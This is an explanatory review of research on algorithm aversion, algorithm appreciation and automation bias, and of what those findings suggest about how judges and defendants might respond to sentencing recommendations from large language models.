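# Algorithm aversion and the acceptance of language-model recommendations in court

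## What is algorithm aversion, and what are judges and litigants being asked to accept?

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose human judgement, or give it more weight, even when an algorithm is at least as accurate. Psychologists have mostly studied it with forecasts, such as how well a business student will do. It might arise in a criminal court when a judge has read the case file and leans towards a sentence of 24 months, but a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, recommends 36 in a written analysis of the same file. The judge, who keeps the power to decide, thinks it over and imposes 27. The defendant then learns that software played a part.

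These facts don't establish whether the judge was averse to the algorithm. The judge might have moved only three months out of distrust of a machine, or might have moved just as far for a colleague.

### The broad and the narrow sense

In its broad sense, algorithm aversion means preferring a human to an algorithm. *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* (Burton, Stein and Jensen, 2020) defines it as reluctance to use "superior but imperfect algorithms". MIT Sloan (2025), announcing a large review of the research, gives the example of a patient who must decide whether to trust an AI diagnosis of skin cancer that is more accurate than a doctor's. The patient in this example need not have seen an AI make a mistake.

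In the narrow sense, algorithm aversion means losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who named the phenomenon in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), illustrate it with a drive to work. A driver leaves the usual route on a hunch, arrives 20 minutes late and shrugs it off. If the GPS had made the same bad call, many drivers would hesitate to rely on it again. Five experiments tested whether people react this way, using an algorithm that forecast better than the human did.

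According to *algorithm aversion*, a reference entry from the German research institute bidt, later studies found people averse to algorithms they had never seen perform, and researchers widened the definition to cover any biased negative assessment of an algorithm compared with a human. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) object that others now cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, which it never reported. Participants in the 2015 study who had seen neither forecaster at work chose the algorithm more often than the human.

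Researchers also disagree about whether aversion has to be a mistake. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) collects two dozen definitions and settles on a strict one, which requires that people know the algorithm is better and still not use it. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) allows for looser uses of the term. Avoiding an algorithm looks like a serious error when the algorithm performs better, may or may not be an error when nobody knows which is better, and is right when humans do better. Sentencing does not fit neatly into any of these cases because people dispute what would make a sentence accurate, so a judge who rejects a recommendation of 36 months may be correct.

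The narrow sense matters more for courts because it predicts that judges will rely less on an imperfect model the more they see of it, even if its record is better than their own. A general dislike of machines, by contrast, might fade as judges get used to a system with a good record.

### Formulas against experts before 2015

The comparison of experts with formulas goes back to 1928, when the Illinois State Board of Parole published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Burgess. He counted how many of 21 facts about each offender were favourable, and three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. According to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting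 who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, where "clinical" means that an expert weighs the facts informally and "statistical" means that a fixed rule combines them. In every study the rule did at least as well as the expert.

Grove and four co-authors extended the comparison to 136 studies of health and human behaviour in a meta-analysis published in 2000. Grove and Meehl, summarising the results before publication, counted 64 studies that favoured the formula, 64 rough ties and 8 that favoured the clinician. A study counted as favouring one method only if the gap was at least about as large as that between hit rates of 60% and 50%. In most of the studies, the clinicians had more information than the formula. So for predictions that can later be checked,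 there is very strong evidence that formulas do at least as well as clinicians, and good but less consistent evidence that they do better.

Many experts did not welcome this. Logg and colleagues trace the first scholarly mention of distrust in algorithms to Meehl's book, which describes the scepticism of experts who heard the results. For decades, the evidence of this resistance was mostly anecdotal. The resistance was also aversion in the broad sense, because the clinicians doubted a claim about formulas and nobody had shown that they abandoned a formula after watching it fail.

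### How researchers measure rejection

One way to measure algorithm aversion is to force a choice. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants that they would make ten forecasts of students' success and earn a dollar for each one that came close enough. Participants then had to choose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine the bonus in all ten rounds. Filiz and colleagues used a similar choice in a setting closer to the courts. Some of their participants played a businessperson deciding whether software or legal specialists should assess the files in criminal cases. The software had a 70% chance of success and the specialists 60%, and success paid the participant four euros. Choosing the specialists lowered a participant's expected payment, and the researchers counted that choice as aversion.

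The forced choice gives a clear measure, but judges rarely face anything like it. A judge who receives a recommendation does not have to either hand over the next ten sentencing decisions or refuse all help. The choice is also harder to interpret when the alternative to the algorithm is the participant's own judgement. Logg and colleagues point out that people tend to overrate themselves, so choosing oneself over the algorithm may reflect self-confidence more than distrust of algorithms.

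The other common measure, weight of advice, allows for partial acceptance. A person makes an estimate, receives advice and gives a final answer. The weight is the share of the distance to the advice that the person travels:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

The judge who began at 24 months, received a recommendation of 36 and imposed 27 scores (27 − 24) / (36 − 24) = 3/12 = 0.25. Staying at 24 would score 0, and adopting 36 would score 1.

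A weight of 0.25 is somewhat low. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets and more than 17,000 people, found that participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. In this case, those weights would produce sentences of roughly 28 to 30 months. People discount nearly everyone's advice, so a low weight on a model's recommendation shows algorithm aversion only if people give the same advice more weight when it comes from a human.

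Algorithm aversion in the narrow sense also requires the judge to penalise the model more than a person for the same error. Suppose a judge gives a model and a trusted colleague each a weight of 0.40, then notices that both have misread a defendant's criminal record in the same way. If the colleague's weight falls to 0.35 and the model's falls to 0.25, the judge has penalised the model more for an identical error. If both fall to 0.25, the judge has only become more careful about advice.

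The measure is hard to apply outside the laboratory because judges do not normally write down a sentence before they see the recommendation. If the model recommends 36 and the judge imposes 27, an observer cannot tell whether the judge started at 27, which would make the weight 0, or at 18, which would make it 0.5. Averages can also hide large differences in how judges use the model, and so in how defendants are treated. If four judges all start at 24, their average weight is 0.25 if each moves to 27, but also if three ignore the model and one adopts its recommendation of 36.

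### Leaning too far the other way

Logg and colleagues used weight of advice to define algorithm appreciation, the opposite of aversion. They gave people identical numbers as advice and varied only whether it was said to come from an algorithm or from people. Algorithm appreciation means giving the advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm. The quality of the advice cannot explain the difference because the numbers are the same.

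Automation bias, by contrast, is the tendency to follow automated advice too readily, including when it is wrong. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from earlier work by Mosier and colleagues, covers two kinds of error. A judge would commit an error of commission by adopting 36 months when the analysis rests on someone else's conviction, and an error of omission by overlooking a mitigating fact because the analysis did not flag it.

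Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, and to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The researchers simulated the suggestions and set the error rate, so the exact figures will not carry over to courts. The review also raises the concern that generative models' fluent, assured prose makes automation bias more likely. This is plausible, but none of the studies it found had tested it directly.

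Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of military cadets, that someone who over-relies on an algorithm cannot also be averse to it, but someone who does not over-rely on it may simply be using it well. The same is true of judges. When a judge overrides a recommendation, meaning that the decision departs from it, we cannot tell whether this shows aversion without knowing whether the recommendation deserved to be followed.

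### The judge receives advice, the litigant receives a decision

Almost all the measures so far apply to someone in the judge's position. A judge can ignore the recommendation, adjust towards it or adopt it, and will face the same choice again in the next case. Over hundreds of cases, a judge can see a model get things right and wrong, and aversion in the narrow sense depends on that experience.

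Weight of advice does not apply to litigants, because they have no initial estimate to revise and no power to set the outcome. A litigant can regard the procedure as fair or unfair, consent to it where the rules require consent, comply with the result, or appeal. Whether litigants appeal may not reflect what they think of the procedure. A defendant may think the use of an LLM outrageous and still not appeal, because an appeal costs money and needs legal grounds. Another may have no objection to the LLM but appeal because of the length of the sentence.

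Litigants also have a stake in what the recommendation is, whereas participants in the standard experiment bet on a forecast and only want it to be accurate. A defendant facing 36 months from a model and 24 from a judge has reason to prefer the judge simply because the sentence is shorter. Studies of litigants therefore have to separate dislike of the procedure from dislike of the result, and what people say about fairness from what they do.

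### A risk score and a recommended sentence

Most of what researchers know about judges and algorithms comes from risk scores, which are statistical estimates of the chance that a defendant will reoffend or miss court. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes how these scores work. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which US courts use before trial, combines nine factors using whole-number weights. COMPAS, a commercial product, appears to be close to a linear formula too. Typical inputs are age, pending charges and criminal history. The judge sees these facts as well as information that no database holds, such as expressions of remorse, and distractions such as the defendant's demeanour.

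A score of this kind estimates only the chance that a defendant will reoffend. A judge who fully accepts an estimate of 65% must still decide how that risk should affect the sentence, and may also give weight to deterrence or to what the crime deserves. A judge may therefore trust the score and still impose a long sentence on a low-risk defendant.

An LLM recommendation covers more of the decision than a risk score does, because it proposes an outcome and gives reasons for it in prose. In the *Judge AI* experiment (Posner and Saran, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o decided a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had also decided. Like the judges, it had to rule on the appeal, not estimate a probability of reoffending. The inputs also differ. A risk score starts from fields that somebody has already filled in, whereas the system in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing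 Prediction* (2026) uses a language model to extract the sentencing factors from each case.

A judge who is given a risk score can accept the prediction and still choose a different sentence, but a judge who departs from a recommended 36 months is disagreeing with the recommendation itself. Judges can also check a written analysis more easily than a score. They have little basis for disputing a score of 6, but an analysis may cite a statute that does not apply or get a date wrong, and a judge with the file open can catch that quickly. The written reasons may also persuade a judge who would have dismissed a score alone.

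### What would have to be true

For the narrow finding to predict that judges or litigants will reject LLM recommendations, three conditions have to hold together.

1. People see the errors. This is less certain than it sounds. Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false output rather than obvious failure. A misquoted statute is visible to a judge who looks it up, but a recommendation of 36 months where 30 would have been right carries no mark of being wrong. A litigant usually sees one case, and has every reason to call an unwelcome result an error.

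2. They hold the errors against the model more than they would against a judge. Sunstein and Gaffe call this "asymmetrical forgiveness". Losing confidence in a model that has made a mistake is ordinary learning, and it becomes aversion only if a human who made the same mistake would have got off more lightly.

3. The loss of confidence changes what they do. A judge may think less of the model and keep moving a quarter of the way towards it, out of habit or because the caseload leaves little time. A defendant may lose all faith in the procedure and have no means of leaving it.

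Judges and litigants could reject a model's recommendations if one of them proved wrong. Sunstein and Gaffe list other motives, including a wish to stay in control and moral discomfort at being judged by a machine. Those motives do not depend on anyone having seen the model err, so an accurate record would not necessarily remove them.

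## What did the original experiments find, and why do people lose confidence?

The idea that people forgive algorithms less readily than humans comes largely from five experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015. Participants forecast real outcomes that the researchers already knew, then bet money on either a statistical model or a human. Some had watched the model make forecasts before betting. No judges took part and none of the forecasts concerned the law, so how relevant the results are to courts depends on why the participants behaved as they did.

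### Forecasting students and airports

In Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory played an admissions officer for an MBA programme. They saw eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how successful the student had been, as a percentile among classmates. Success combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and career progress two years later. The researchers told participants that analysts had used the same kinds of facts about hundreds of past students to build a model.

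The researchers then divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the student's true percentile after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each with the true percentile, but made none of their own. A third made forecasts and saw the model's alongside them. The control group skipped this stage. Everyone then had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's for ten more students, and earned a dollar bonus for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

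The other four experiments varied this design:

- Study 2 (206 people) showed everyone both forecasters and varied the rule for paying the bonus.
- Study 3a (410 people, recruited online) used a different task. Participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by the number of departing airline passengers, using five facts such as population and the number of major airports. They had ten practice rounds and one paid forecast.
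- Study 3b (1,036 people, also online) repeated Study 3a with a larger sample.
- Study 4 (354 people) returned to the MBA students, but participants chose between the model and somebody who had taken part in Study 1.

The model's forecasts were more accurate than the humans' in all five studies. For students' success, the model's forecasts had a correlation of .53 with the actual results, compared with .16 for the human forecasts. In the airline task, the correlations were .92 for the model and .69 for the humans. The average human error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Of the 741 people who saw both the model's and the human forecasts, 83% saw the model do better.

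### How people bet

Two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, give the number of people who bet on the model in Studies 1 and 3b.

| What participants had seen | Bet on the model, Study 1 (students) | Bet on the model, Study 3b (airports) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
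| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

In Study 1, 64% of the people who had not seen the model perform chose to bet on it, compared with 24% of those who had. In Study 3b, the figures were 57% and 43%. Seeing their own errors made no significant difference to people's choices in either study.

The gap was smaller in the task where the model had the larger lead, so people may respond to how good a model is. However, the two studies also differed in their participants and payment rules. Seeing the model make errors cannot be the only reason people reject it, since about a third of the control group in Study 1 turned it down without having seen any of its forecasts.

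Confidence followed a similar pattern. On a five-point scale, the control group in Study 1 rated its confidence in the model at 3.04, while people who had seen only the model's results rated theirs at 2.49. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, which was not a statistically significant difference. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that participants learned more from the model's mistakes than from their own, even though their own were larger.

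### Some of the lost confidence was deserved

In Study 1, betting on the model would have earned an average bonus of $1.78 out of a possible $10, which means its forecasts came within five percentiles of the truth about 18% of the time. The control group guessed 47%, while people who had watched the model guessed 28%, which was still too high but much closer. Those who watched it had expected a very good model, and they were right to think less of it after seeing its forecasts.

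Participants were wrong to choose their own forecasts, which came close enough only 14% of the time. People who had seen both forecasters estimated the model's success rate at 37% on average and their own at 32%, yet 77% of them still chose their own forecasts.

People also lost confidence in themselves after practising, unlike the driver in the GPS example, who shrugs off their own errors. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states perfectly and expected to get about 17 right themselves. Estimates were about half as high among people with experience of the task: those who had watched the model expected 15 from it, and those who had practised expected 8 from themselves. The model actually got 6 right, and people got 2. Although people lowered their estimates for both, they mostly stopped betting only on the model.

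This could happen even if people judge machines no more harshly than humans. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, which suggests that people want the model to have a clear lead before they give up human judgement. If both estimates halve, the model's expected lead also halves, from about 14 states to about 7, which may no longer be enough for some people. A judge who expects great things from a language model would then have more confidence to lose than one who expects an ordinary assistant.

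Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing the model perform reduced bets on it by more than the change in confidence could account for, so a shrinking lead in confidence is probably not the whole explanation. But they collected the confidence ratings after participants had chosen, so some people may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice.

Participants in every group thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. This counts against another explanation, suggested by earlier writers, that people want perfect forecasts and think only a human can make one. Among people in Study 3b who rated the model's chances of perfection above their own, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

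### How well the finding holds up

Seeing the model perform made people less likely to bet on it in all four studies that tested this, and the overall effect was highly significant each time. A stricter test compares people who had never seen the model perform with people who had seen it beat the human. In Study 3a, the difference was not significant on this stricter test, and the overall result is fragile because it depends on seven people out of 309. The p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if seeing the model had no effect, was .030 when the comparison included everyone who saw both forecasters. It rose to .111, well above the usual cut-off of .05, when the researchers left out the seven who had not seen the model win.

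Dietvorst and colleagues also disclose that they ran Study 3b because similar studies before Study 3a had given weaker results. The published experiments may therefore make the effect look somewhat stronger than it would across all the studies they ran. But Study 3b is reassuring because it had more than twice as many participants as Study 3a and passed the stricter test with a p-value of .002.

Later attempts to find the effect have had mixed results. The one published replication of Study 3b found an effect of similar size, according to *Replication report resources*, a guide to repeating the experiment. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller looked at a series of decisions people made after bad advice from an otherwise good adviser. Their results did not confirm algorithm aversion, but with only 87 participants they could easily have missed a moderate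 effect.

It seems safe to say that people shown a model's errors in a forecasting task often become less willing to bet on it. How much less is uncertain, and the 40-point gap in Study 1 is a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere. The original experiments also did not include a model many times more accurate than the human. The researchers presume that people would stay with a model if its advantage were large enough, but they did not determine how large.

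### Do people judge the same mistake more harshly?

In the 2015 experiments, the model and the human erred on different students and by different amounts, so the experiments did not compare reactions to identical mistakes. In four of the five studies, participants were also comparing the model with themselves rather than with another person. Two later sets of experiments kept the errors the same and changed only whether a human or an algorithm had made them.

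Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, suspected that people are harsh on the less conventional option, which is usually the algorithm. They asked 594 people to read about a college that tested its admissions screening by trying to pick out, from 100 old applications, the 30 students who had failed to graduate. Some participants read that a human officer had missed 16 of the 30, and others that an algorithm had. The researchers also varied which of the two was described as the conventional method. The conventional method had done the job for ten years, 85% of the field used it, and the system depended on it.

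When relying on a human was conventional, 55% of participants recommended the human for future use after the human had failed the test, but only 11% recommended the algorithm after it had failed in the same way. When relying on the algorithm was conventional, 18% recommended the human and 19% the algorithm. In a second study, 605 people read about quality checks on loudspeakers. When the algorithm was the conventional method, 31% recommended it after it had made errors, while only 7% recommended the human after the human had made them.

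Participants rated the algorithm's errors as more serious and worrying than the human's even when the algorithm was conventional. In the admissions study, the gap was 0.78 points on a six-point scale when the human was conventional and 0.31 when the algorithm was. Something about machines besides their novelty also seems to matter.

These were opinions about fictional organisations, and the researchers did not preregister either study. Telling people that 85% of a field uses a method gives them a reason to think it works, so participants who stood by the conventional option may have been reasoning sensibly. Still, courts today resemble the version in which algorithms fared worst, because human decision-makers are established there and language models are new. If the same pattern holds in court, a model's errors will count against it most in the first years of use.

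Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, found no such harshness when they asked people to predict what would happen next. In a preregistered experiment, they showed 900 people the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures and asked, for each, whether to count on the next outcome being a success. They told some participants that an AI model had produced the sequences by predicting share prices, others that a person had done so, and others that the sequences came from rolls of dice.

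Participants who saw a list made up mostly of failures were slightly less likely to rely on the person than on the AI, the opposite of what we would expect if people held errors against machines more. Participants also reacted in much the same way to streaks of success or failure from the AI and from a person.

Participants then received good or bad news about their performance and chose whether an AI or a person would provide one last sequence. After bad news, 47% of those who had been following an AI stayed with AI, while only 12% of those who had been following people stayed with people. This gap partly reflects a general preference for the AI, because most participants in the human group switched to it even after good news. Herold and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how the news affected whether participants stayed with their source.

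The two sets of results may be consistent, because the studies measured different reactions. Herold and colleagues asked people to predict the next outcome, while Tariq and colleagues asked how serious an error was and who should have the job in future. People might expect an AI and a person with the same record to do about equally well next time, yet blame the AI more for its failures. The distinction matters in court because a judge deciding whether to consult a model again has to predict its reliability, whereas a defendant who received a wrong sentence has more reason to think about blame.

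### Some mistakes matter more than others

In all of these experiments, an error is either a number too far from the truth or an entry in a list of failures. But a person who sends a traveller to the wrong side of town makes a different impression from one who sends them to the wrong city, even if both mistakes cause the same hour's delay.

In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman define a blatant mistake as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. In their first experiment, participants avoided an algorithm that had made blatant mistakes. The second and fourth experiments compared blatant mistakes with others that were just as wrong but harder to spot. Participants avoided the adviser more after blatant mistakes, both when it was a predictive model in an estimation task and when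 it was an LLM in a reasoning task.

In those two experiments, people avoided another person after a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. This is the most serious challenge to the idea that people forgive machines less. If people drop a human adviser for the same mistake, they are reacting to the mistake, and it may matter little that a machine made it. The third experiment directly replicated an influential study of algorithm aversion, and its results suggest that blatant mistakes contribute to the aversion found there too.

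The results come from a conference abstract that gives no effect sizes, so "much like" may hide a modest difference between people and machines. They also do not show that the original experiments found only a reaction to blunders. But they could explain why some studies find a strong effect and others find none. Share prices, for instance, are hard for anyone to predict, so a wrong prediction does not look foolish.

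The 2015 data may also help explain why a blatant mistake might especially damage confidence in a model. Participants rated the model as better than humans at avoiding obvious mistakes but worse at learning from mistakes. A model that makes an obvious mistake therefore fails at something people thought it was good at, and people may doubt that it will improve.

A judge who finds that a model has invented a precedent will probably stop trusting it. This would be a reasonable response to bad work, and the judge would probably also stop trusting a clerk who did the same. A recommended sentence that is a few months too long may not reduce that trust at all, because it does not look wrong. A judge could therefore keep trusting a model despite many serious errors that are hard to see, and stop trusting it after a few embarrassing but harmless ones.

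Müller-Trede and colleagues found that increasing participants' expertise weakened their reaction to blatant mistakes. Perhaps experts can tell that a glaring error is weak evidence about the rest of the work, while a novice has no other evidence. Judges might then be more forgiving than laypeople of a blunder that both can see, but they will also catch legal errors that laypeople would miss. A litigant is more likely to notice a wrong date or a description of somebody else's conviction, and may have little else by which to judge the model.

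### Giving up one's own judgement

Participants in Study 1 chose whether to bet on the model's forecasts or their own. Participants in Study 4 chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and were more willing to bet on the model. Dietvorst and colleagues infer that aversion may be stronger among people whose own forecasts the algorithm might replace, though they caution against comparing separate experiments. Seeing the model err still made participants in Study 4 less likely to bet on it, so attachment to one's own judgement cannot explain the whole effect.

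A judge considering a model's recommendation is closer to the participants in Study 1, because accepting it means giving up some of the judge's own judgement. A litigant is closer to those in Study 4, because the alternative to the model is another person. This gives only a weak reason to expect more resistance from judges than from litigants. The stranger in Study 4 was an anonymous participant with no special skill, whereas a judge has training and legal authority, which litigants may value.

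Study 2 suggests that a judge's self-confidence could matter as much as any opinion of the model. When the researchers paid for every forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, which made success much easier, fewer people chose the model than under the other payment rules. Participants under this rule were about as confident in the model as the others were, but more confident in themselves (3.20 out of 5, compared with 2.67). Sentencing may resemble this easier task, because the law often allows a range of sentences. A judge can feel sure of having chosen an acceptable one and see little need for help.

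### Judges rarely learn the right answer

Participants in the 2015 experiments saw the true answer straight after each forecast. Within a short session, they could see how far the model had missed and, if they had made forecasts too, how far they had missed themselves. Courts almost never provide this feedback. A judge who imposes 27 months is not then shown the correct sentence. If the aim was to prevent reoffending, the result may take years to appear, and nobody can observe what the same defendant would have done after 36 months. An appeal court may correct a legal error, but the judge will never learn the right length for most sentences that are somewhat too long or too short.

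The lack of a true answer in court could weaken algorithm aversion, since people cannot react to errors they do not see. It could also produce something that looks like aversion but has a different cause. In the laboratory, feedback exposed the errors of both forecasters, whereas in court the obvious standard for comparison is the judge's own view. A judge who leans towards 24 months may treat every recommendation of 36 as the model's mistake and never consider that 24 could be wrong.

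A mathematical model by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, described in Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, supports the worry about missing feedback. They studied a person who supervises a machine making critical decisions, and found that the setting itself can prevent the person from learning whether the machine decides better. The person may then keep overriding a good machine without being prejudiced against it.

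Without feedback, people can also accept bad recommendations. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Marking resembles sentencing more than forecasting does, because experts must judge quality and no later event reveals the correct mark. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the experts were more likely to let an unfairly harsh score stand when they believed an AI had given it. If judges behaved the same way, they could express doubts about a language model and still impose the excessive sentences it recommended.

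## When do people prefer algorithms, and what does that predict for sentencing?

The education experts who distrusted AI but let its harsh marks stand fit a wider pattern. In many experiments, people follow an algorithm more readily than a person, at least until they see it fail. This may not hold in a criminal court, where the human alternative is a trained judge and the decision affects one person's liberty.

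### The same advice under two labels

In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. Some read that the number was the average guess of people in an earlier study, and others read that an algorithm had computed it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged the guesses. Participants moved 45% of the way towards the number when told it came from an algorithm and 30% when told it came from people.

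The effect size was d = 0.42. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If a judge leaned towards 24 months and received a recommendation of 36, the two weights would produce sentences of 29.4 and 27.6 months, so the label would change the sentence by a little under two months.

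The effect also appeared in tasks that might seem unsuited to algorithms. When people predicted how much a stranger would enjoy a particular date, they gave advice a weight of 0.38 if it came from an algorithm and 0.26 if it came from people (d = 0.44). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict this result, and on average the researchers expected people to give the human advice more weight.

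Another experiment reused the airline task from the 2015 study, without showing anyone how the model had performed. Of those choosing between the model and another participant, 88% bet on the model, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model and their own estimate. Both groups had about the same confidence in the model, so the gap probably reflects people's regard for their own judgement.

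These results are weaker evidence of enthusiasm for algorithms than they may seem. The human advisers were mostly other participants, and none was a professional comparable to a judge. People also used the algorithm's advice less than they should have. In a further experiment, 671 participants received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that pooled the estimates of 314 people. They gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's 0.24, although Logg and colleagues calculate that they should have adopted the algorithm's estimate outright. A judge could likewise give a model's advice more weight than a colleague's, but still too little.

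### Hypothetical and real judgements

Logg and Schlund (2024) argue that studies of algorithm aversion and appreciation reach different results largely because some ask for hypothetical judgements and others for real ones. A person who imagines needing advice may favour a human, but rely on the algorithm when they have a real estimate to get right. Logg and colleagues describe a study of hypothetical judgements by Promberger and Baron, in which people who imagined themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation of an operation more often than a computer's.

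This explanation can account for some of the general reluctance to use algorithms, but not for the original finding. Participants in the 2015 study bet real money and still became less willing to use the model after watching it perform.

Hypothetical choices do not always produce aversion either. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) asked 211 people to imagine investing part of their income with the help of either an algorithm or a human expert. They varied the expected return and the investor's control over the final decision in the same way for both advisers. The average answer was 3.75 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Schaap and colleagues also cite Himmelstein and Budescu, who found that people's stated preference for human advice did not predict whether they used it.

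Two meta-analyses allow a broader check. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants in experiments on how consumers respond to AI. The average was d = −0.21, where a minus sign means that people favoured the human. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to the human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to the AI about 56% of the time. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants.

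If Logg and Schlund are right, aversion should be weaker in studies that observed what people did. *Descriptive Statistics*, the results file Zehnle and colleagues put online, gives some support for this. The average was −0.14 in studies that measured behaviour and −0.23 in the rest, but the gap could easily be chance (p = .29). Paying participants according to their choices made a similarly small difference. In the few field studies, the average was slightly more negative than elsewhere. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but none of these three comparisons is statistically significant by itself.

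Qin and colleagues found the reverse, with appreciation more pronounced in attitudes than in behaviour. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on customers, fits Logg and Schlund's account better, since it found that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but value their performance. So a survey in which judges object to language models would be a poor guide to how they use them, as judges could rely on the models more or less than their answers suggest.

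### What the averages suggest for a court

Neither meta-analysis gives an estimate for sentencing. The closest figure is Zehnle and colleagues' average of −0.45 for legal and public-safety decisions, a category that covers more than courts. This average is more than twice as negative as the overall figure, but it comes from only 28 effect sizes, and its margin of error runs from about −0.2 to −0.7. Neither review reports a separate figure for moral decisions. High-stakes decisions averaged −0.28 and low-stakes ones −0.17, but the difference was not statistically significant.

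The overall average is a poor predictor of the effect in any one setting. Zehnle and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −1.20, a very strong preference for humans, to 0.78, a strong preference for AI. The features of each study are more informative, and *Descriptive Statistics* gives the average effect for several features that matter in court.

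| Kind of study | Average d |
|---|---|
| Legal and public safety | −0.45 |
| Operations and management | −0.12 |
| AI has extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| AI has limited autonomy | −0.05 |
| Human alternative is an expert | −0.27 |
| Human alternative is not an expert | 0.01 |
| AI performs worse than the human | −0.53 |
| AI performs as well as the human | −0.23 |
| AI performs better than the human | −0.11 |

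The figures for experts partly explain why Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation. Their studies compared an algorithm with laypeople, and across the literature people show no aversion to algorithms in that comparison. People do show aversion when the alternative is an expert, as it is for a defendant who could have a judge decide without AI.

A recommendation leaves the judge with the final decision, and aversion was close to zero where the AI had limited autonomy. The difference between limited and extensive autonomy was highly significant. The legal average of −0.45 therefore probably overstates how much judges will resist. It may be more accurate for defendants, who do not control the outcome.

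Some of these patterns are unsettled. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion to robots, at −0.83, and much weaker aversion to AI that researchers called an algorithm, an assistant or a system. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms. Courts are not considering robots, but the disagreement is a reason to be careful with differences found by comparing one set of studies with another.

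### Capability and personal treatment

Qin and colleagues propose a capability–personalisation framework, in which people favour AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task does not call for personal treatment. They expect aversion if either condition fails.

To test this, the researchers had coders rate the 93 kinds of decision in the studies on both dimensions. Where both conditions held, people favoured AI (d = 0.27). Everywhere else, they favoured humans (d = −0.50). The online supplement, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, breaks the results down further. These are the averages after the researchers removed eight outliers:

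| | Personal treatment less necessary | Personal treatment more necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Capability made a large difference in impersonal tasks. In tasks that called for personal treatment, people were about equally averse to AI whether or not coders rated it as capable. This counts against the expectation that proof of accuracy will win over defendants. The evidence is more limited than the size of the review suggests, though, because the figure of −0.43 comes from 27 effect sizes in 14 samples. Participants may also have seen each kind of decision differently from the coders who judged it.

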